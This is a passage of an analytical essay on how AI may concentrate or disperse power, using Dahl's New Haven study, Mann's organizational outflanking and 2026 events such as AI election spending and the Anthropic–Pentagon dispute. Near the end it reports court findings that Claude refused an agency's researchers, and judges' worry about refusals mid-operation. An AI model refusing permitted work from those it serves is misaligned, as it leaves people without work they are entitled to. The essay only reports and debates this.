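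A large enough loss of share can also endanger the income itself. The people with 225 may use their advantage to change the tax system or the labour laws, and then the 75 won't last. How likely this is depends on who they are. The owners of five companies could agree on a plan much more easily than ten million pensioners with shares in AI companies.

### The argument that AI makes everyone more capable

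People who expect AI to spread power usually have something like this argument in mind:

1. AI increases what its users can do, and this does not reduce what anyone else can do.
2. Most people will be able to use it, because a model is expensive to build but cheap to copy.
3. People who start out behind gain at least as much from it as people who start out ahead.
4. People who can do more are better at protecting their interests.
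5. So AI leaves most people with more power than they had.

There is good evidence that AI makes some people more productive. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond reported in 2025 that an AI assistant helped about 5,000 customer-support workers resolve 15% more problems per hour. Inexperienced workers gained the most and the best workers hardly gained at all, which supports the idea that AI helps less skilled people catch up.

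In a trial in Kenya, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave some small-business owners an AI mentor and found the opposite pattern. The mentor made no difference on average, but owners whose businesses were already doing well did about 15% better with it, and those who were struggling did about 8% worse. The support workers' assistant suggested replies that had worked for the best people in the same job, but the Kenyan owners had to decide what to ask and which advice to ignore. AI probably narrows gaps when somebody has set it up for a particular job, and may widen them when users have to rely on their own judgement.

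Some of the largest gains may be going to the people who build AI. METR very roughly estimates a doubling in speed at Anthropic, which would be a much bigger effect than the one on support workers, though the two figures measure different things.

Access to AI has spread fast. Economists at OpenAI and Harvard reported that about 700 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, were using ChatGPT every week by July 2025, and that use was growing fastest in poorer countries. Anthropic reported less even use of its own model, Claude, that year. Relative to their working-age populations, people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as the world average, and people in Nigeria a fifth as much. People with access to a chatbot also differ in how much AI they can use, because running a model all day is expensive, even though copying it is cheap. By 2025 both companies were selling subscriptions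 at $200 a month alongside their free versions.

The profits were far more concentrated. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, increased its profit from $4.4 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to $72.9 billion two years later. Workers received almost none of the money. In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish study, chatbots saved their users about 3% of their working time without measurably raising their pay. Even the AI developers had not done especially well by then, and OpenAI reportedly lost about $5 billion in 2024.

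The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that people who can do more can better protect their interests. This holds when the obstacle is ignorance, as when a chatbot tells somebody that she can appeal against a benefits decision. But if she faces an opponent with the same tools and more money, she may write a better letter without getting a better result.

### Dahl in New Haven

A group can be far richer than everyone else without ruling, as long as other people have more of the other sources of power. The American political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Who Governs?* (1961) that this was true of New Haven, Connecticut, a city of about 160,000 people.

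In 1957 Dahl defined power as A's ability to get B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Read points out that a good teacher has this power over a pupil, who gains from it. But Dahl looked for power in disputes that one side won and the other lost, so in practice he studied only distributive power. Morriss (1972) explains in *Power in New Haven* that Dahl thought writers who believed in a ruling elite had sloppy criteria for identifying one. Dahl's own criterion was that the supposed elite had to disagree with other groups and regularly get its way.

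He applied it to three issue areas: urban redevelopment, public schools, and the parties' choice of candidates. The mayor and his staff started most new programmes and then persuaded the business community, Yale and the public to support them. Businessmen could often block a proposal that would cost them money, but they rarely started anything. Hardly anyone had much influence in more than one area, and the exceptions were mainly public officials.

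Dahl called this pattern dispersed inequality. People can use many kinds of resources to influence officials, and nearly all are unequally distributed. But people who have a lot of one resource are often short of others, no single resource decides most issues, and almost nobody lacks all of them. The opposite is cumulative inequality, where the same people lead in everything. New Haven was once like this, when a small group of patrician families held the wealth, social standing and public offices. Political dominance later passed to Irish and then Italian Americans, whom Dahl called the "ex-plebes", according to The American Prospect.

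In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Domhoff re-examined the evidence, partly using interview transcripts that Dahl gave him. Dahl had compared 231 families who went to a debutante ball with 238 business leaders, and found only 24 people on both lists. Domhoff thought the ball was a poor guide to the upper class and used membership of three social clubs instead. By that measure, 24 of the 25 directors of the city's largest bank belonged to the upper class. The bank was at the centre of a network of firms linked by shared directors, which included 54 of the 60 local firms with assets of at least $1 million. One of the mayor's redevelopment staff had told Dahl's assistant that nothing in town happened without the bank's approval. The assistant noted that this sounded like a quote from Floyd Hunter, a leading proponent of the view that elites run cities.

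Shared clubs and directors show that the businessmen knew one another, but they don't show that the businessmen got their way. Domhoff's evidence about redevelopment is stronger. He found that a Yale trustee had lobbied the federal government to fund it and that the Chamber of Commerce had fully backed the programme. Dahl took redevelopment as a sign that the mayor led and business followed. But if business had wanted the same thing all along, the case doesn't show who was leading, and it doesn't meet Dahl's own requirement that the two sides disagree.

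Other critics said that Dahl missed the issues that powerful people had kept from coming up. Dahl later moved partway towards his critics, and in 1976 he and Charles Lindblom wrote that business was not just one interest group among many. Manley, in *Neo-Pluralism*, treats this as a second version of their theory and criticizes both versions for neglecting class. But the distinction between dispersed and cumulative inequality is useful whoever was right about New Haven.

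### How easily one resource buys another

Inequalities pile up when a lead in one resource can be turned into a lead in the others. Domhoff compares power to energy in physics because one kind can become another, as when economic power becomes political power or religious power becomes military power. Inequalities stay dispersed because such conversions are difficult, and AI could make them easier.

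Suppose three groups in a town have these resources, in invented units:

| | Money | Time | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property company | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Residents' association | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Doctors | 2 | 2 | 6 |

A different group wins each of three disputes. Campaign money decides a vote on local taxes, time spent on objections and hearings decides a planning application, and technical knowledge decides the safety rules at a hospital.

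Now suppose AI lets anyone buy time or expertise with money, one for one. The residents spend their 2 of money on the planning dispute and reach 8. The doctors do the same in the hospital dispute. The company spends 7 on each of those disputes, reaches 9 in both, and has 6 left for the tax campaign, where nobody else has anything left to spend. It wins all three. The residents can bring a third more effort to planning disputes than before, but they now lose them, and those were the only disputes they used to win.

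The exchange rate is made up, and the real one surely differs between resources. Six of the many resources that Dahl listed or discussed show how much AI's effects can vary.

Judging by profits so far, money seems to be becoming more concentrated. It is also becoming more useful, because it can now buy work that used to require willing people.

**Time** was an advantage for people without much money, since a retired resident can sit through more hearings than a busy executive. AI saves everybody some time, but it also makes time much easier to buy or fake. Fakery was already a problem in 2017, before language models were any good, when the US telecoms regulator asked for public comments on its internet rules. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments were fake. Broadband companies had paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced about 8.5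 million of them, or roughly 50 cents each. One student sent another 7.7 million using simple software, so cheap fakery can also help people who aren't rich. But it hurts people whose influence came from taking the time to write their own letters.

AI makes public information easier to use, because it can find an alarming paragraph in a 400-page planning document. But private information becomes more concentrated, because AI suppliers can see how their models perform before anyone else does, as METR found at Anthropic.

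AI spreads expertise more than any other resource. A small charity can use it to get a decent first draft of a legal argument for almost nothing. Companies could always hire lawyers and engineers, but AI lets them do without the ones who would object. So AI may help people who lack expertise while weakening people whose only resource was their expertise.

**Organization** takes less work for everyone. AI can write a group's newsletter, translate it and remind members to pay their subscriptions. Groups with many members benefit less than they might seem to, because part of their influence came from supplying candidates with volunteers, and a lobbying firm with no members can now use AI to do some of the volunteers' work.

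**Votes** are still distributed equally, and no country lets software vote. The New Haven politicians Dahl studied paid attention to citizens because they wanted their votes. A donor can't simply buy votes, and has to change voters' minds or the options on the ballot. That is expensive and unreliable, as AI investors found in 2026.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks funded largely by the AI industry spent heavily on opposite sides of the US midterm elections. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and Public First wants stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports how much they raised, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) covers the spending and results.

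| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main named backers | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, its co-founder Dario Amodei |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (two races still uncalled) | 10 |

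Public First's spending figure is self-reported. Federal filings up to 20 October show smaller sums because they leave out the last two weeks and count only some kinds of spending. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* (2026), which relays CNBC's analysis, puts the sums in the filings at about $34 million for Leading the Future and $39 million for groups that want stronger safeguards.

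Leading the Future's 85% success rate is less impressive than it looks, since many of its candidates had safe seats. Its best-known victory was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, in a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. It spent about $8 million against him, but Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and he still lost, 39% to 35%.

Both networks put most of their money into primaries, where turnout is low and many voters have never heard of the candidates. According to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), which draws on an analysis by The Intercept, only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. In one such race, Leading the Future spent more than $4.1 million on a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, a heavily Republican state, and she lost.

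Much of this fits Dahl's theory. Two-thirds of voters told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertising that benefited Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that the group's funders oppose. Brockman dropped plans to give the group another $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested. He needed their expertise, which limited what he could do with his money.

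The case for cumulative inequality is that AI money paid for both sides. Two networks of AI investors favored different candidates in a Manhattan race and spent $23 million on it between them. NDTV Profit describes both networks as unabashed promoters of AI. Elon Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times the two networks' combined election spending. His spending was not mainly about AI, but he owns an AI company and a social network, and he led a government cost-cutting effort in 2025. Probably no one in Dahl's New Haven led in so many areas at once.

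Money also has more effect when its owner wants to block a law than when they want to pass one. A federal AI law needs a majority in the House, normally 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so 41 senators can usually stop one. Leading the Future's spokesman also pointed to the 60-vote requirement after the election. In a CNBC poll, 52% of registered voters wanted companies to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules for it. These voters vastly outnumber the donors, but most of them have never met, and it took a poll to show that they agreed.

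## Why unorganized majorities comply

In the opening chapter of *The Sources of Social Power*, Mann argues that large majorities put up with arrangements they dislike because they have no organization of their own and live inside organizations that other people control. He calls such people organizationally outflanked. *Outflankers Or Outflanked?* (Alraies, 2024) explains that the metaphor comes from the military manoeuvre of moving a force round to an enemy's side or rear. The American voters who want a pause in AI development outnumber the people who run AI companies, but they lack the companies' payrolls, lobbyists and meeting rooms.

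Mann thought this hard to avoid. *Institutions and law* quotes his view that people need institutions to achieve routine goals together, and that this makes inequality part of the routine. Nurses need a rota, and whoever draws it up can give her critics the night shifts. The nurses can't weaken her by abolishing the rota, because they need it to know when to work.

### Fear, consent and mistaken belief

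Suppose 1,000 people work in a warehouse, nearly all of them think the pay is unfair, and nobody strikes. They may be afraid of losing their jobs. They may think the owner has a right to set wages, in which case they consent. Or they may wrongly believe that the firm can't afford to pay more, and would change their minds if they saw the accounts.

Outflanking can work without changing anybody's mind. Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers, each of whom would gladly strike if at least 300 others did. If they all walk out, everyone is happy to stay out, and if nobody does, everyone keeps working. The firm only has to keep the workers from finding out about one another's willingness to strike. If it runs ten shifts of 100 people who never meet, no worker will ever see 300 colleagues stop work.

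Fear still plays a part. The workers probably want 300 others to join them because a firm can't easily sack that many people. But the threat of dismissal works only because the workers can't act together. It wouldn't be credible against all 1,000 of them.

Mann already doubted that consent explained much of people's compliance. In a 1970 article, he reviewed British and American surveys and found that working-class people often had no consistent view of whether their society was fair. Many accepted their position because they saw no realistic alternative, an attitude he called pragmatic acceptance.

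He does rely on belief elsewhere. He told Adereth that peasant revolts tended to fail because the rebels kept their faith in the monarch and blamed his evil counsellors. The English rebels of 1381 were organized well enough to take London, but they went home after Richard II promised to free them from serfdom, a promise he cancelled within weeks. Outflanking explains why such revolts were rare better than it explains why this one failed.

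### How the few get round the many

Hierarchy gives the few a ready-made way to act together. If each manager can supervise ten people, an owner can reach 10,000 workers through 1,110 managers (10 + 100 + 1,000), and an order passes through only three of them to reach any worker. To act together, the workers would have to build a similar structure from nothing, usually after work and without pay.

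The division of labour separates people who might otherwise act together. Skilled and unskilled workers have different grievances, and employers can divide workers further by keeping pay secret. In *Frameworks of Power* (1989), the sociologist Stewart Clegg noted that managers can arrange time and space so that one group of subordinates is invisible to another.

Control of communication has a similar effect on whole populations. In a 2013 study of nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors concentrated on posts that might bring people together in the street, even when these supported the government. Posts that attacked the government were no more likely to be removed than other posts. Mann's theory would predict this of a government that fears organization more than criticism.

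The few can also hold out longer if they control supplies. Before the British miners' strike of 1984, the government had built up large stocks of coal at power stations. The country avoided power cuts, many miners in Nottinghamshire kept working, and the strikers went back after a year without an agreement.

Clegg refined this account by asking what the outflanked know. Some don't know the rules, or don't realize that there is a contest. Others understand it but are isolated and don't know who else is in their position. Still others know all this and comply anyway, because they have worked out that resistance would hurt them more than it could help. Explaining the situation to this last group won't help. Alraies adds an example from research on workplace bullying, in which confidentiality rules meant to protect people who complain also stop them from finding one another.

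Researchers are still arguing about the book. Its second edition prompted *Frameworks of power redux*, in which Carter, Badham and colleagues complain that management scholars have forgotten power. Researchers have done little to test outflanking itself. Alraies found only 37 works that discussed it, and little in them about its causes other than power.

Piven, in *Challenging Authority*, takes nearly the opposite view, that social change comes from disruption by ordinary people, through strikes, sit-ins and riots. In 1977 she and Richard Cloward had argued that formal organizations often dampen protest, because their leaders recruit members when they should be causing trouble. Four students began a sit-in at a segregated lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, in February 1960, and within two months there were sit-ins in more than 50 cities. This seems to support Piven, but the sociologist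 Aldon Morris later showed that the protests had spread through existing Black churches, colleges and youth groups. The students didn't need a new organization because they already belonged to several, which fits Mann's account.

Majorities sometimes organize. Domhoff thinks class conflict has been important only in ancient Greece, early Rome and the capitalist era, because non-owning classes usually lack the means to organize over a wide area. Mann told Adereth that organized workers and peasants changed states substantially, though less than many expected, and that the large factories and unions behind those gains are now declining.

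### Agents in place of managers

An owner who can coordinate through AI agents no longer needs all 1,110 managers. Having fewer managers saves money, but it also removes people who could slow a plan down, warn the workers or tell a journalist. If each manager has an independent 1% chance of leaking a secret plan, the chance of a leak is about 10% with ten managers (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and a leak is almost certain with 1,110.

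Middle managers can also lead resistance. Mann told Adereth that discontented provincial gentry led some peasant revolts. The gentry could read, knew the neighbouring landowners and had some practice at giving orders. A ruler who governs without them has fewer potential rebels inside his administration, but he has created many outside it, with grievances and time to spare. Managing people also takes judgement that models still lack, so for now a firm that sacked all its managers would probably be easier to outflank than one that kept them.

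AI may help unorganized majorities overcome the first two of Clegg's obstacles. In June 2024 young Kenyans protested against a finance bill that would have raised taxes, and a developer used ChatGPT to build a chatbot that answered questions about the bill. The protesters had no party or union behind them. They stormed parliament, at least dozens of people died, and President Ruto refused to sign the bill. Social media probably did far more than the chatbot, but a long bill can keep people ignorant of what it contains, and AI can explain it in a minute.

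AI agents could also help with isolation. An agent could privately ask each warehouse worker how many coworkers would have to join before she would strike, and announce a strike only if enough people would join at the same time. American unions already do something similar without AI. They quietly collect signed cards, and can ask for an official election once 30% of a workplace has signed. But an agent could finish in an evening the conversations that take organizers months, and hold them in every language the workers speak.

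The workers would have to trust the agent with a list of everyone prepared to strike, which would be very useful to their employer. So the balance between the two cases depends mostly on who controls the tools. If the few own the tools that the many use to organize, they can read what is in them, change them or switch them off. The workers' new organization is then another one that others control, and in Mann's terms they are still outflanked.

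Apple has twice made it harder for protesters to coordinate, without any dramatic decision. In October 2019 it removed from its app store a map that Hong Kong protesters used to follow the police, saying that people had used it to target officers. In November 2022, shortly before large protests in China, it limited a feature that lets iPhones in China receive files from strangers nearby to ten minutes at a time. Protesters had been using the feature to share political posters. Apple said it wanted to reduce spam and later made the same change worldwide, so its motive is unclear, but the limit affected protesters either way.

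Open models, which anybody can download and run, are harder to withdraw. They need a decent computer and tend to be weaker than the best commercial systems, but explaining a bill or translating a leaflet doesn't require the best system. Competition between suppliers also helps, unless one government can pressure all of them. Even a group that runs its own model needs a phone network to reach its members.

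Withdrawing a tool openly can also backfire. Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms in September 2025. Young people who were already angry about corruption protested, police killed at least 19 of them on the first day, and the prime minister resigned the next. A quiet change to one feature is probably a greater danger to people who organize with other people's tools, because it doesn't show everyone at once that they share a grievance, as a blanket ban does.

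### Cameras and protest

Better tools for organizing do not reduce the third obstacle, the risk people take by resisting, and governments have mostly used AI to increase that risk. The best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) combined records of 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government procurement contracts, and found that local governments bought significantly more facial recognition and high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

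To test whether the purchases worked, they used the weather, which affects whether people protest but not how aggrieved they are. Weather that usually brought people out to protest led to less unrest in places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition. The purchases also helped the sellers, which produced about 49% more software products over the following two years, including products for commercial customers.

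The weather comparison is clever but not conclusive, and the four economists say they can't estimate the effect on unrest directly. Places that buy many cameras may also hire more police or censor more. The unrest data come from news reports, so tighter censorship could make a town look calmer than it is.

Facial recognition removes the protection that a large crowd gives protesters. Suppose, for illustration, that joining a protest brings someone 2 units of benefit and being identified by the police would do her 100 units of harm. If detectives can identify 50 people in a crowd of 10,000, her risk is 0.5% and her expected harm is 0.5, so she goes. The risk falls further as the crowd grows. If software identifies 30% of any crowd, her expected harm is 30 whatever the crowd's size, so she stays home. The police can't imprison 30% of a million people, but calling their employers may be enough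 to deter them.

Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases in 2023 and found that facial recognition had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. The political scientist Xu Xu reported in 2021 that an older Chinese police system, which linked databases across counties, led local governments to spend more on security, arrest more activists and provide fewer public goods. His finding suggests that a government that can identify its opponents sees less reason to please everyone else.

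The technology is also spreading. In a second 2023 paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest, but found no such pattern for American AI. The imports of Chinese surveillance AI coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' institutions. This doesn't show that the imports caused the decline, since those institutions may already have been getting worse.

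Surveillance has not made protest impossible. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against the zero-Covid policy, some holding up blank sheets of paper. Police traced and questioned participants afterwards, but the government dropped most of the policy within two weeks. It also had other reasons to do so, including a weak economy and a variant that it could no longer contain. The lockdowns had already removed one obstacle to protest, because hundreds of millions of people knew that their neighbours had the same complaint.

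### People inside the companies

Employees of AI companies should be the hardest people to outflank, because they know the rules, they can reach one another, and their employers still need them. In July 2026 some of them published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which at least shows that they can still find one another and agree on a text. But a letter tests only Clegg's first two obstacles. Signing one takes much less sacrifice than refusing to work, and the company can carry on as before.

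Even signing a public letter can have serious consequences. In 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had made departing staff promise never to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the condition. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks, and six of them signed anonymously.

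Letters have worked better when backed by a credible threat. In 2018 around 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025, when there was no comparable employee revolt.

In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days. Nearly all the employees had organized, but they were trying to restore their boss, which is much easier than restraining him, and they had another employer to go to, a large investor on their side and a leader with every reason to help them.

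The protest over Greg Brockman's political donations is a better sign, because OpenAI's employees opposed one of their own leaders and he gave way. In all of these cases, the people complaining had leverage because the companies needed them. Anthropic and OpenAI are both trying to automate AI research, and the more they succeed, the less leverage their employees will have. The people best placed to organize may therefore have the least time to do it.

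## How new power networks arise, and whether AI companies are one

The companies those employees work for were marginal or did not exist a decade ago. OpenAI began in 2015 as a small non-profit laboratory, and a group of its former employees started Anthropic in 2021. Both now negotiate with governments. Mann called this kind of rise interstitial emergence. People who want something that existing institutions don't provide build a new network in the gaps, or interstices, between those institutions. If the network grows strong enough, the old institutions have to reorganize around it.

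Mann explains why institutions always leave gaps in *The Sources of Social Power*, in a passage reproduced in Counago and Spaves' blog post *Interstitial Emergence* (2014). Institutions pull people's economic, religious, military and political networks together, since farmers need law and armies need food. But people keep "tunneling ahead" towards their goals, sometimes in defiance of the institutions and sometimes without intending any effect on them. The Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca had already argued that a new source of wealth, or a growth in the practical importance of knowledge, unsettles a ruling class. Whereas Mosca pictured new elites replacing old ones inside the same society, Mann thought new networks often had new boundaries, as when capitalism produced both national economies and a much wider trading world.

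### Merchants under weak kings

One of Mann's main cases is medieval European merchants, who had unusual autonomy under weak kings. The Church supplied enough shared norms for strangers to trade. Domhoff contrasts these merchants with those in China, whom the state tightly controlled. This contrast is very broad, and Mann later admitted that he had underestimated how much Europe owed to Asia and Islam.

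The merchants grew rich in places and trades that kings barely controlled. They had their own money and ships and made their own rules. Merchant courts settled disputes, and town charters kept lords out. The Hanseatic League, a network of mostly north German trading towns, defeated the king of Denmark in a war, and a treaty of 1370 gave it four of his castles for 15 years.

Rulers and merchants then came to need each other. Merchants wanted protection from bandits and petty lords, and began to see wars as a way to win markets, so they lent kings the money for larger armies. Nobles had needed little help from kings until spear-carrying infantry beat mounted knights in a series of battles between 1302 and 1315. After that, nobles too began to look to the state for protection. Eventually, only states with the support of both merchants and nobles could afford to fight. The alliance could be dangerous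 for the merchants. Edward III of England borrowed heavily from the Bardi and Peruzzi banks of Florence and stopped repaying them, and both banks collapsed in the 1340s.

This history suggests four signs of a new power network. It grows where no authority controls it, it has resources of its own, and it makes its own rules. Later, the established powers either absorb it or reorganize to deal with it.

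A power network can start without much wealth. *Ideology transcendent* (Mann, 2013) describes how Christianity spread through all the major classes of the Roman Empire, mostly without central command. Emperors persecuted it, then adopted it in the fourth century. By the end of that century they were enforcing its doctrines, so it is hard to say whether the empire absorbed Christianity or Christianity absorbed the empire.

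### A strategy with a similar name

The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright used "interstitial" differently, to describe a deliberate way of changing society. Balch (2024), in *Why Algorithms Remain Unjust*, summarizes Wright's three strategies. Symbiotic change works through existing institutions, often the state, to give ordinary people more power. Interstitial change builds alternatives at the edges of the existing system, and ruptural change dismantles the system and replaces it. Wikipedia, one of Wright's own examples, is an interstitial alternative. Mann's merchants, by contrast, just wanted to sell cloth, and their effect on feudal society was mostly a by-product.

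OpenAI began closer to Wright's meaning than most companies do. Its founders said they wanted to develop AI for the benefit of humanity without having to earn a return for investors, although rich donors funded the laboratory and its future users had no say in it. It set up a profit-making arm in 2019 to raise money for computing, and in October 2025 it became a for-profit company in which the original non-profit holds about a quarter of the shares. By then it was a more ordinary business than the alternative its founders had planned, and its effects were much larger.

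Balch doubts that much of a gap is left for planned alternatives. Volunteers can write free AI software, but the main tools they use come from Meta, Google and Nvidia or depend on those companies' money. Anyone who wants to train a large model also has to rent computing power from a big company.

### Growth and money

AI companies show the first sign fairly well. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no major government had a law in force written for general-purpose models. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act left them out, and lawmakers added rules for them later. The companies also trained their models on books and web pages without asking the authors. Anthropic was already selling its models when it agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

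But the US government is strong enough to control AI companies, unlike medieval kings, who were too weak to control merchants. Mann told Adereth that states themselves deregulated financial markets in the late twentieth century because powerful people inside each state thought it was in their interest. AI companies may likewise owe much of their freedom to politicians who chose to leave them alone, a choice the government can reverse. The industry's election spending is partly an attempt to influence that choice.

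The companies' own resources have grown very quickly, though the public has to rely on company statements and leaks.

| | Figure | Date | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, annualized revenue | Over $20 billion | End of 2025 | Company statement |
| OpenAI, annualized revenue | Nearly $70 billion | September 2026 | Leak |
| Anthropic, annualized revenue | Over $65 billion | July 2026 | Leak |
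| OpenAI, valuation | $852 billion | March 2026 | Price in a funding round |
| ChatGPT, weekly users | Over 900 million | February 2026 | Company statement |

Annualized revenue is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so it overstates what a fast-growing company has earned in a year. Axios and Reuters got the leaked figures from unnamed sources. A report in mid-August had put OpenAI's annualized revenue at just over $40 billion, so either it rose by about 70% in seven weeks or the two figures measure different things. None of these figures comes from audited accounts. A valuation is the price that a few investors paid per share multiplied by the total number of shares, so it isn't cash that the company holds.

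### What the companies depend on

Medieval merchants lent money to kings, whereas AI companies have mostly had to raise it from others. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which rents computing power from both. Google also sells a rival model. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of cloud services from Microsoft, which owned about 27% of OpenAI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips.

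These suppliers have a great deal of power over the AI companies, in Emerson's sense, but they also depend on those companies. A cloud provider that has built data centres for one customer would struggle to replace a $250 billion order. Anthropic has reduced its dependence by using chips from Amazon, Google and Nvidia, so none of the three could easily shut it down alone.

Some of the leading AI developers are established companies moving into a new business. Google designs its own chips, owns its data centres and was already one of the world's most valuable companies when it began training language models. Mann allowed for such cases when he revised his theory in 2012. He wrote that major changes happen when new networks meet older institutions that are themselves changing, and gave capitalism as his example of such an institution. On that view, OpenAI and Anthropic may be a new network,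 or they may just be the current form of capitalism. The case that they are new would be stronger if armies and governments, as well as markets, had to reorganize around them.

AI companies also need permission from states. OpenAI could not complete its 2025 conversion until the attorneys general of Delaware and California had agreed not to oppose it, and both set conditions. A medieval town that bought a charter from its lord was in a similar position, because the lord's successors could try to revoke it.

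### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies write rules for their customers and train their models to follow those rules. In 2026 the US military rejected one company's rules. According to Anthropic's court filing, as summarized in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025 under a special policy for government customers. That September it demanded that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

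Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) describes the Pentagon's position as being that it must be free to use whatever it buys for any lawful purpose, without a private seller deciding how. Elected governments have a reasonable case for this, since a minister would also object if officials refused lawful orders, and voters can't remove Anthropic's directors.

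Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first proposed invoking the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Days later, on 27 February 2026, he instead declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth also told military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, which could have cost the company far more than losing its own contract, worth at most $200 million.

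The military could not easily do without Claude either. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that Claude was "deeply embedded" in military systems. According to the report, the Pentagon was still using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran after announcing it would switch to other suppliers.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished the company for criticizing it in public, and permanently blocked the first designation. In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the second on 25 September, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that both rulings can stand because the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an adversary,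 while the other covers manipulation by "any person". The Washington majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that whether the law applies depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

The Pentagon had some evidence for its fears. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that a refusal in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law also required malicious intent.

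The majority also found that Claude's training could constrain the military even if Anthropic couldn't access the model after delivery. Medieval guilds could set rules for how their members made cloth, but they couldn't build limits on its use into the cloth. A company that builds its rules into a product keeps some influence over how a state uses it, and two judges took that influence seriously enough to let the state exclude the product. This is reasonable evidence that AI companies show the third sign, though only while the state keeps using their models.

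In practice, the ruling is narrower than the original ban, because it lets the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its own contracts but does not bar the company from the rest of the federal government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed this on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small number to base a prediction on.

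### Independence, absorption or fusion

The East India Company shows how much power a state can let a company gain before absorbing it. Mann cites it as an example of merchants with a private army. England chartered the company in 1600, and by the early nineteenth century its army was larger than Britain's own. Parliament began to regulate it seriously in 1773, when the company needed a government loan, and took India away from it in 1858. AI companies have no soldiers, so a government could absorb one much faster. Hegseth's first proposal would have been a step toward doing so.

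The US government has since become more involved with the companies without taking them over. On 29 September, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies. The companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the Associated Press reported that the accord amounts to self-policing. The next day, an official confirmed to Reuters that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. On 4 October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Choosing an intelligence chief suggests he sees the companies partly as a national security asset.

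The European Union has stronger legal powers but no leading AI company to absorb. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but that would hurt European users as well as the company.

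The American case is best described as partial fusion of AI companies and the state, with the state as the stronger partner. In the introduction to *An Anatomy of Power*, Schroeder reads Mann as saying that nineteenth-century industry greatly increased what states could do, and that states adapted it to their own ends without fundamentally changing who held power over whom. AI companies seem to be following the same course. The government wants their models, and the companies need its permits, contracts and courts. For example, a federal judge protected Anthropic from the Pentagon.

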